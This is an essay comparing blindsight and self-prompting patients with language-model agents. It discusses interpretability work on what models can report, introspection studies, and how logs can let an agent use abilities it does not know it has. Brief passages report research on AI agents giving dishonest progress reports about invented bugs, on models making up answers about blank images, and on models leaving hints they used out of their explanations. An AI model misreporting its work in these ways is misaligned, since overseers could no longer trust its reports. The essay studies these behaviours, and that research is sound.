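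Andrew Young, a neuropsychologist, suggested in his commentary that experience gives people the confidence to act. He imagined a bridge of transparent plastic over a ravine. Someone who knew exactly where the bridge was would still hesitate to step onto it, and would probably feel for it first. Young thought patients might similarly call their answers guesses because they have no visual experience to support them.

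Somebody who had crossed the bridge every day for a year would probably walk straight out. If conscious experience matters because it gives people confidence, a long record of success might replace it, and a patient who had learned to trust his guesses should be able to act on them.

Block also warns against inferring a thing's function from what happens when it is missing. Suppose that Martians destroy a drinking fountain in the Pentagon to discover its purpose. Pipes burst, people rush out of their offices to see what happened, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices. Losing V1 could have similar side effects. For example, patients learn to turn their heads, and after years of doing so they may have stopped using visual information from the blind side at all.

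### The patient who prompts himself

Block then asks us to imagine a blindsight patient who has been trained to guess at will about his blind field, without being told to. Eventually the answers just occur to him. He says he knows there is a horizontal line on his blind side even though he doesn't "actually see it". Block calls this superblindsight and compares it to the way some people just know what time it is or which way is north.

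The patient can reason from this information and act on it, so he has access to it. If we take his word, he has no visual experience of the line. (He does experience having the thought that a line is there. The claim that there is no experience concerns the state of his visual system that produces the thought.)

Someone who prompts himself does not necessarily have superblindsight. He might be cueing himself, as DF did, and inferring that the line is horizontal from his inclination to say so. The superblindsight patient does not have to interpret an inclination, because the answer comes to him as a thought about the line.

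Practice might turn self-cueing into superblindsight. A learner driver works out from the sound of the engine when to change gear, and after a year just knows. A patient who had interpreted his own inclinations thousands of times might likewise stop noticing them and just know the answer. It may be impossible to say exactly when his self-cueing became superblindsight.

The thought experiment shows at most that self-prompting without visual experience is conceivable, and Block claims no more than this. He knew of no real case, doubted that Helen was one, and thought the apparent absence of such patients was striking and needed explaining.

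A real case would help to choose between three models he describes. In the first, from the psychologist Daniel Schacter, experience is a gateway that information has to pass through to reach the system that reasons and plans. In the second, a single system is responsible for reasoning, planning and experience. In the third, information reaches the planning system first, and experience is a by-product with no influence on action. A genuine superblindsight patient would be strong evidence against the gateway and single-system models, since the patient would be planning with information he didn't experience. The by-product model allows for such a patient, provided that something has also cut the connection from planning to experience.

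### Whether superblindsight is access without experience

Kauffmann (2004), in *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further*, denies that superblindsight is a case of access without experience. He argues that "weak dispositional states" should not count as access-conscious. A dispositional state tends to produce some result under the right conditions. The patient's visual state might be like this, if all it does is tend to produce a thought about the line. The patient would then reason with the thought, which he experiences, and never with the visual state itself.

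Block comes close to conceding this point in a note on his definition. He says that if an unconscious state causes a conscious one with the same content, the unconscious state shouldn't count as access-conscious if its content becomes usable only through the conscious one. Superblindsight seems to fit this description exactly.

But the same could be true of ordinary sight. When a sighted person sees a line, a state of her visual system leads her to believe a line is there, and she reasons from that belief. If that extra step rules out access in the superblindsight patient, it may rule it out in her too. To keep the objection, a critic has to explain why her visual state is directly available and the patient's isn't. Answering that she experiences hers would assume what the critic is trying to prove.

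Kauffmann suggests reserving the term "access" for a person's reflective consciousness of an experience, which would make access without experience impossible by definition. But we still wouldn't know whether a patient could learn to tell, unprompted, that there is a line on his blind side. If he could, he would be able to use the information for his own purposes, whatever we called the state that supplied it.

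Brogaard (2011), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, also disagrees with Block and argues that accessible information is always experienced, but she still thinks that blindsight is unconscious vision. In her view, patients who report some awareness may have a "cognitive consciousness" of what is there, with no distinctly visual experience. The superblindsight patient would then be conscious of knowing about the line but not of seeing it. He could prompt himself without visual experience, but this would still involve consciousness because he would consciously have the answer.

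Before Block's article appeared, Daniel Dennett had argued that training a patient to cue himself would restore his consciousness of the blind field, and that this experience would differ from normal sight only in how little it contained. Dennett also objected that Block takes the patient's word for what he experiences, even though what a person can say is the best test of access. If experience is separate from access, it is unclear why the patient's report should be evidence about it.

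Dennett asks us to make the comparison fair by giving the patient equally detailed information on both sides. Suppose he effortlessly reports a bright orange X in his blind field, about two inches high, in an italic typeface, with a grey smudge on one arm. Few people would believe him if he added that he had no visual experience of it. If instead he could only tell an X from an O on his good side, people would wonder what he meant by saying he experienced the letter there but not the one in his blind field.

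Block replies that detail can't explain the difference between conscious sight and blindsight. With closed eyes, most people can still distinguish a few levels of light and dark. They experience the difference, though it carries very little information. A blindsight patient who correctly points to a light or chooses between two letters may have at least as much information, yet report no experience. This is a good reply to the claim that experience is just rich information, but it is less effective against Dennett's full view, which also considers how much influence the information has. A person with closed eyes can use the little information available for any purpose, whereas the blindsight patient can use his only to answer the experimenter.

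Block grants that superblindsight can't settle this dispute. He distinguishes the poor access that real patients have from the medium access of the superblindsight patient and the high-quality access of normal sight. Someone who thinks experience is just high-quality access can accept that the superblindsight patient lacks it. But medium access would be enough for self-initiated use, because a man who knows that something is moving on his left can turn his head.

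Other philosophers have changed the case to remove the remaining differences. In *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), Charles Siewert imagined a person whose self-prompted judgments about her blind field are as good as those she makes with blurry conscious sight. She can also reflect on the difference between the two. This answers Dennett's demand for a fair comparison by making her conscious sight worse, which is easier to believe than an orange X that nobody sees.

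Declan Smithies has used cases of this kind to ask whether the patient would have good reason to believe the thoughts that occur to him. He holds that experience justifies beliefs about what we perceive in a way that unconscious information can't. If Smithies is right, a patient who didn't know how often such thoughts had been correct would have no good reason to trust a sudden thought about a line, though seeing his past scores could give him one. He might still be able to use the information without that reason, since people often act on thoughts they can't justify.

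### Training the blind field

By 1995, Block had followed up several reports of training that seemed to produce something like superblindsight, and each had failed. Researchers have since trained many more patients, mainly to restore some of their sight.

In 2006, Arash Sahraie and colleagues, including Weiskrantz, published a study of 12 patients who practised every day for three months. On each trial, the patients guessed whether a flickering grating or a grey dot had appeared in the blind field. According to Scientific American's *Subconscious Sight*, their correct answers rose by up to 25 per cent, and they could detect fainter gratings than before. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* adds that they did better on standard visual field tests. The training worked deep inside the blind field, where earlier researchers hadn't expected improvement.

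Raninen and colleagues trained patients twice a week for about a year to detect flicker and tell letters apart, until they did about as well on the blind side as on the good side. But these patients showed no improvement on a standard map of the visual field. Sylvie Chokron and her colleagues gave nine patients tasks that included pointing at targets, recognising letters and comparing a stimulus on one side with one on the other. All nine improved at the tasks, and eight had a significantly larger visual field afterwards.

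Better guesses alone wouldn't make much difference to unprompted use. Suppose that training raises a patient's score in a two-interval task from 60 to 85 per cent. By the formula for that task, his sensitivity, $d'$, rises from about 0.36 to 1.47. If he keeps GY's criterion of 1.87 when nobody is asking him to guess, the share of objects he responds to goes from

$$\Phi(0.18-1.87)\approx 0.05 \quad\text{to}\quad \Phi(0.73-1.87)\approx 0.13.$$

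Even a large improvement in the laboratory would still leave the patient ignoring about seven in eight objects at home. To produce anything like superblindsight, training has to make him more willing to act on unaware visual information, as well as increase how much of it he has.

The visual-field tests are therefore more informative than the guesses. In such a test, the patient typically presses a button whenever he notices a light, without being told that one has just appeared or being offered two answers to choose from. Chokron's eight patients had apparently begun to respond on their own to lights they used to miss, although they were still in a laboratory and had been asked to look for lights.

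The mapped visual field can also grow for other reasons. A patient who becomes more willing to press the button will hit more lights by luck, and one who lets his eyes drift towards the blind side will see more of them with his intact field. Some patients also recover without training. Zhang and colleagues found improvement in about 38 per cent of patients within six months of injury. Researchers would need to record eye movements, count false alarms and compare trained patients with untrained ones to rule out these explanations.

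In another type of training, patients practise at home by detecting lights at the edge of the blind field, where some sight often remains. Among 302 people who did this for six months, the visible area grew by an average of 4.9 degrees, a strip about 17 centimetres wide at a distance of two metres. Roughly three quarters said they felt more confident about their vision. But according to *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia*, the neurologist Jonathan Horton objected that the improvement showed up only on the device used for the training, and that the field hadn't grown on a standard test.

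### Whether awareness came with practice

The two accounts of Sahraie's study seem to conflict about awareness. According to Scientific American, the patients generally reported being more aware of the correct answer after training. According to *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia*, the claim was that sensitivity could improve without the patient's awareness. Both could be right if patients became more accurate even on trials where they reported no awareness, and also had fewer such trials.

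"Aware of the correct answer" is ambiguous. It could mean that the patients started to see the grating faintly, as Phillips would expect, or that they felt sure it had been the grating without seeing anything. In the second case, they had moved towards superblindsight, though an experimenter was still prompting them. Brogaard argues that this second kind of awareness gives no reason to call blindsight conscious vision. The patients could help to settle which meaning is right by saying after each trial whether they had seen something, felt something or just known.

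DB had far more practice than any of these patients. Scientific American suggests that over the decades he may have developed an intuition for when something is about to appear and learned to trust it, which would make him a promising candidate for superblindsight. But his feeling of a finger pointing through the screen disappeared when he couldn't predict which side the patch would appear on. The feeling therefore would not reliably alert him to things in a street, and he would need some other reason to guess there.

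Practice at guessing may also work against self-prompting. Block reports that the patients who do best in such experiments tend to be those researchers judge most passive. He also describes people with alexia, who can read only letter by letter. They guessed better about words shown for a quarter of a second than about words shown for two seconds, perhaps because the longer time tempted them to try to read. As one patient's reading improved, their guesses about the meanings of unread words got worse.

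Block calls his explanation of these results highly speculative, and alexia is a different condition from blindsight. Still, DB also found guessing easier than straining to see. A patient who asks himself "what is on my left?" may start trying to see it and so lose the answer he would have given by guessing. He would have to learn to ask the question without trying to see.

### Whether unprompted use came with it

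There is less evidence about everyday life. In early work by the neuropsychologist Josef Zihl, patients who had practised locating targets in the blind field said they saw better in daily activities. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* concludes more generally that training can make patients aware of perceptions they would otherwise neither know about nor use. That conclusion rests partly on Chokron's own study, and she is one of the review's two authors.

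Reports of this kind can't show that patients use blindsight unprompted. People who learn to search the blind side with their eyes also say that their lives improve, though this training restores no vision. Zihl's patients might have started looking to that side more often because they had spent weeks attending to it. They would have started doing this themselves and benefited from it, but they would have been acting on what they saw with the intact part of the visual field.

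Nobody seems to have trained a patient specifically to prompt himself. A researcher could begin with ordinary forced choices, tell the patient after each one whether he was right, and then remove the signal that starts each trial. She could then test whether he still reported objects on his blind side while busy with something else.

The order in which his abilities changed would help test the gateway model, which requires him to experience the objects before he begins to use them or at the same time. If he began to report them reliably while still choosing "no experience" on a graded scale, and described knowing about them the way people describe knowing the time, he would be the patient Block imagined. If a faint experience always came first, across many patients, Van Gulick and Flanagan would have much better evidence than the example of a patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water.

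## Language models: whether a planner needs to know its own abilities

Language models are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Many now work as agents that break a goal into steps and choose the next step themselves, so the patients' cases raise the practical question of whether a system that plans for itself could use an ability it doesn't represent itself as having. Researchers can do something close to removing a single thought from a model to see whether its next action depended on it, which they can't do with a patient.

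A few authors have compared language models with blindsight patients. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of their results on Anthropic's model Claude "have the same structure as the case of blindsight".

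### What a planner may be missing

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and part of its network responds differently to forged ones. Like a patient, the agent may lack access to the content, if this signal never reaches the processes that choose the next step. Or it may lack knowledge of the capacity, if it leans slightly towards "forged" without knowing that such leanings are right nine times in ten. It may also not know what it is, for example that it is a language model, or which version.

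The patients' cases are relevant to whether a planner needs access to the information an ability uses, and whether it needs to know that it has the ability. DF can use an object's width to guide her hand but seldom for anything else, and GY knows that he has blindsight. But all of the patients know that they are people with brain injuries, so their cases can't show how a planner would manage without knowing what it is.

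Anosognosia is a condition in which paralysed patients deny that they are paralysed. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) borrows the term to examine whether models know that they are running in quantized form, with their numbers rounded to save memory. The invoice agent could be wrong about such details of its construction and still have an accurate idea of how well it spots forgeries, and the reverse is also possible.

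### A count that guides line breaks

A language model passes each piece of text, or token, through a stack of layers. At layer $\ell$ and token $t$, its state is a long list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of this state that a model can put into words. They computed how a small change in a layer affects the final layer $L$, at the same token or a later one, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

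$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging picks out words that the model could produce in many contexts, rather than a connection that holds in only one text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states made up of a few of these word patterns.

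In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a short passage set in lines of similar width. When it had to continue the passage, it broke lines at about the right column, so something in the network was tracking the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the J-space. The researchers tried replacing any count in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding count in the sixties, and the line break did not move.

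When they asked for the number of characters instead, number words appeared in the J-space at twenty places in the text, and the model answered 46. The same replacement now changed its answer to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the model answered F, or S after the replacement, although it never had to output a number. The pattern held across eleven passages.

The count guided an action without being available for report, as in blindsight. But when asked, Claude gave the right number, whereas DB denied seeing anything and had to guess. A better comparison may be a person who climbs the stairs at home without ever having counted them, but could if it mattered.

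This difference matters for a planner. An agent designing a page could probably get the count whenever it asked itself the right question, and the first-letter test suggests that it can retrieve a number as an intermediate step in another task. But the researchers wrote the question in that test. They don't know what makes information enter the J-space, and they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will cause it to enter.

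The method could also have missed something, because it finds only concepts that have a single-token name, and in another experiment it worked poorly for small numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, since the method found the counts easily once a question required them.

### Changing what the model can report

A concept can be in the J-space without affecting what the model does. In a second test, the researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the J-space whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed Claude's answer when it was asked to name the language. It also changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when Claude was asked for a famous author in that language. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted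 into the passage.

Multi-step reasoning depends much more on the J-space. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to six. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

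The researchers then built a fuller representation of each intermediate concept without using $J_\ell$, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer to match the new concept on 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped the much larger outside part. When they swapped the outside part while holding the J-space fixed, the answer changed to match on 6 per cent of trials. Much of the information a network contains about a concept can therefore contribute very little to its reasoning.

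When the J-space was suppressed more broadly, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge the sentiment of a text, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step dropped almost to zero. It kept much more of its accuracy on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working. A written intermediate result no longer has to stay in the J-space. DF did something similar when she traced a line in the air to copy it.

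Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggested a version of the exclusion task that Persaud and Cowey gave GY. Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as croissants and the Louvre for France, and had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the concept from the early layers of the J-space, Claude could still name it when asked to, but it also named it about five times as often when told to name a different one. GY had the same trouble on his blind side, where the instruction to name the empty quadrant hardly changed his answers.

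Phillips's objection about GY applies here too. The model can name France when France is only slightly ahead of the alternatives, but it may need a stronger signal that France is the forbidden answer in order to avoid naming it. Removing part of the representation could therefore leave enough for naming but too little for avoidance, even if both tasks used the same information. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger removals would show whether avoidance fails gradually and simply needs more of the signal.

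Dehaene and Naccache also hold that to route information flexibly, a system must maintain a model of its own capacity. If they are right, a planner would need to know its own abilities. But they accept that the J-space already exists in a model trained only to predict text, before it is trained to act as an assistant, and that this earlier model doesn't seem to monitor itself. That makes their requirement look too strong, unless the earlier model monitors itself in a way that nobody has detected.

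The same finding shows that having access to content is different from knowing what one is. Gurnee and colleagues found that the earlier model's J-space had no settled point of view, and that the assistant's perspective came with later training. None of the patients is a comparable case. These findings come mostly from a company studying its own models, and Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations* confirms that the company invited the two neuroscientists to comment, so outside groups should repeat the main tests on other models.

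### When the report doesn't match the ability

Claude answered correctly when somebody asked about the line width. A closer parallel to the patients would be a model that uses information well but answers incorrectly when asked about it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for this mismatch in 21 open models released in 2024. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature that made only one of them grammatical. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences, and separately asked it which was better English or whether each was acceptable.

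Both methods gave mostly correct answers, but they agreed with each other surprisingly little. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It came to about 0.25. If both methods were right 85 per cent of the time, for example, they would agree on about 75 per cent of pairs even if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to about 81 per cent.

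Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no advantage. The answers seem to draw on knowledge of grammar that similar models share, rather than on special access to the model's own probabilities.

This mismatch is weaker than the one in blindsight, because the models answered the questions well. The largest models did even better when asked than when the researchers compared probabilities. A planner writing grammatical English would lose little by relying on either the answers or the probabilities.

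*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a much clearer case. The researchers trained a model to choose products for 100 invented characters, each of whom gave different features different weights. There were five features for each product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training showed the model which product to choose but never stated the weights. The researchers then worked out the weights from the model's choices and asked it, in a separate conversation, to report them.

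| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reported weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At the earlier stage, the model's preferences guided its choices well, but it could barely report them when asked. Its reports improved greatly with further practice at choosing, although nobody trained it to report anything. The improvement also shows that the model could learn to report numerical weights, though the earlier model might have done better with an easier question, such as which feature mattered most.

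Atkinson and colleagues think the model's preferences were at first represented in layers too late for the processes that produce reports to use. As training continued, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where those processes could apparently use them. In a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences accurately, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers led to much better reports. In this case the model lacked access to the content of its preferences, so telling it that it chose well would not have explained its choices.

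Practice doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one family of models, only the largest model's reports became accurate again, and two of the smaller models ended up reporting preferences that tended to be the opposite of the ones they acted on. An agent that relied on such reports to make plans would do worse than one that ignored them.

### Reading an internal state off one's own output

A model can sometimes get information about itself by self-cueing, as DF did. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini about its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. When asked directly, Gemini usually answered that it had none. When told that it had a temperature and asked whether it was high or low, Gemini described its recent answers as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated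 that the setting was low. It did not answer the same question correctly when the temperature was high.

Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They think the temperature estimate qualifies because the temperature setting shaped the text that Gemini used as evidence. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Gemini most likely imitated what human poets write about their work.

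Critics object that the model has no privileged access to its own state, because anyone else could have made the same estimate from the same text. This is a reasonable objection to calling the estimate introspection, but it matters less for planning. DF's tracing was useful to her even though somebody watching her hand could also have read the slope. The bigger weakness of the Gemini example is that the model learned from the question that the setting existed and what the two possible answers were.

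Other researchers report that models have better access to their internal states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) lists several studies, including one by Lederman and Mahowald, in which models detected concepts that researchers had injected into those states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such results might be evidence of access consciousness, though not of experience. Geiping also describes the main doubts, which are that a model may have learned to imitate introspective reports, or that its report may be accurate without depending on the state it describes.

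Geiping avoids some of this dispute by choosing states that researchers can check. Some models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. He trained such models to report which expert ranked highest at a given layer. With 256 experts, a random guess would be right 0.4 per cent of the time, and nothing obvious in the text indicates the answer. He reports that models learned to answer questions of this type without losing their other abilities.

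So training can sometimes enable a model to report an internal state. Knowing an expert's number probably doesn't help an agent decide what to do, but Geiping also trained models to report how uncertain their next-word predictions were. Knowing that uncertainty is closer to knowing the capacity, because it can help an agent decide whether to check an answer before acting on it.

### Objects that go unmentioned

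The closest parallel to the claim about unprompted use comes from models that interpret images. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), researchers added a clearly visible disc to 12 chest images and showed them to four models. The models mentioned the disc on 0 to 70 per cent of trials when asked to count the pairs of ribs, and on 67 to 96 per cent when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

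The models could evidently report the disc, but often didn't until they were invited to. But a person who is asked to count ribs may see a disc and leave it out because it isn't a rib. A fairer test of unprompted use would make the disc relevant to the task. If the disc hid part of a rib, for instance, a model that could use what it had detected should warn that its count might be wrong.

A missing mention is ambiguous in other experiments too. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) describes a test with misleading hints in both the text and the image. One model made 49 errors in the direction of the hints. In 35 of these, its explanation mentioned only the text hint, and in eight it mentioned the image hint at all. The model may have missed the image hint, or it may have used it without mentioning it.

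*To See or To Please* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect from the internal states of nine models whether they had received a real image or a blank one. The models still made up answers to questions about blank images, at rates from 1.1 to 99.4 per cent. The paper cautions that a signal the classifier can detect may play no part in the model's decision, in which case it would be no use for the model's own planning.

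A wrong answer can't show that the information is absent. DF's answers alone would never have revealed what her hand could do. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three models 51 tests designed for people. The models recognised ordinary objects very well but did badly on more basic features. A model that misjudges an angle in a test might still handle it correctly when controlling a robot arm, so researchers would need to test both its answers and its control of the arm.

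### Predicting success before trying

An agent often has to decide whether to attempt something, but it rarely needs to describe its abilities. *Introspection in LLMs* distinguishes asking a model to describe an internal state from testing whether it can use that state. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, recent models can base decisions on their confidence in their own knowledge, though individual models tend to act with too much or too little confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) also finds such abilities, but describes them as coarse, dependent on context and apparently different in kind from people's.

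Judging whether one knows a fact is easier than predicting whether one can complete a long task, where an early mistake may spoil everything after it. To show that such predictions matter, researchers would have to change an agent's estimate of its own success without changing its ability, then see whether it attempts different tasks.

A simple calculation suggests how much a wrong estimate could cost. Suppose that an agent attempts a task only if it expects to succeed at least 20 per cent of the time. It starts with an estimate of 5 per cent, held as firmly as if it had seen one success in 20 attempts, but its true success rate is 70 per cent. If it updates in the usual way, its average estimate after $n$ attempts of its own is

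$$\frac{1 + 0.7n}{20 + n},$$

which reaches 20 per cent after six attempts. But the agent never makes the first one, because 5 per cent is below its threshold. It could keep perfect records for years and never discover the ability.

The agent in this example has everything it needs for the task except the knowledge that it has the ability. A patient who never tries to use his blind field because he expects nothing from it may be in the same position. Someone has to get the agent to try a few times, or it needs a habit of trying things that look unpromising. A reward can have the same effect as an instruction, as it did for Helen.

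### Logs and standing instructions in place of a prompt

Once the agent has made some attempts, a log of the results can replace the instruction to guess, as a score sheet could for DB. A log is especially important for language models because, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, a conversation leaves no lasting change in the model's connections. Claude will start the next conversation without the log unless it is supplied again. Similarly, *Anosognosia in LLMs* cites studies in which watching a video of themselves made paralysed patients with anosognosia more aware of their condition.

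The log has to come from the agent's real work. GY's guesses would mislead him on a street where obstacles are rare. Similarly, even if an agent does well in a test where half the invoices are forged, most of its flags could be wrong at work if forgeries are rare there. In that case, it should treat a flag as a reason to check the invoice more closely, not to refuse payment.

A log can also reveal content that the agent can't report. Atkinson and colleagues recovered the model's preferences by finding the weights $p$ that best fitted its choices between products with features $x_A$ and $x_B$:

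$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-p\cdot(x_A - x_B)}}.$$

An agent with a record of its own choices and a calculator could do the same. After 1,000 steps of training, the model reported its weights inaccurately but chose well, so it could have made a few hundred choices, fitted the weights to them and used those weights to search a shop's catalogue. This would be a statistical form of self-cueing, and it would work even if the model could never report its preferences accurately.

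Like the score sheet, the log doesn't indicate when the agent should use an ability. A standing instruction can, such as "before paying any invoice, decide whether it is genuine and check the log to see how reliable such decisions have been." Each time an invoice arrives, this instruction specifies when to decide, what to decide and the possible answers. A person told to consult his blind field at every step would soon tire of it, but software can easily repeat a check thousands of times. Language models also suit this arrangement because they respond only to input, so the program that runs an agent already has to start each step.

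Whether the use then counts as self-initiated depends on who wrote the instruction. If a developer wrote it, the agent is following a prompt given in advance. If the agent wrote it for its own later steps after noticing a pattern in its log, the later uses are self-initiated, because nobody else chose when to answer, what question to answer or why.

Training might make even the written rule unnecessary. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted records of a model's work, asked it to reflect and trained it to answer with ethical principles. This training also changed the model's behavior when they tested it without interrupting it or asking it to reflect. On tasks where an earlier agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the related concepts from the J-space raised the score again, to 0.22.

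That experiment concerned honesty, and nobody has shown that the same method works for neglected abilities. To test this, researchers could train a model to answer "what could you do here that you haven't tried?" at random points in a task, then check whether it uses more of its abilities when it works uninterrupted. The equivalent test for patients would be to ask them for months what is on their blind side, then observe them on a walk during which nobody asks.

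None of these substitutes requires the agent to know about itself. Researchers could label the agent's judgments in the log as the output of "component K", without indicating that K is the agent. If the agent consulted K and used the answers to plan well, it would be using an ability that it didn't represent itself as having. Researchers could test the same agent with the log labelled "component K", with the log labelled "your own judgments", and without a log. If the agent planned equally well with either label and much worse without a log, it would have needed to know that the ability was available and how reliable it was, but not that the ability was its own.
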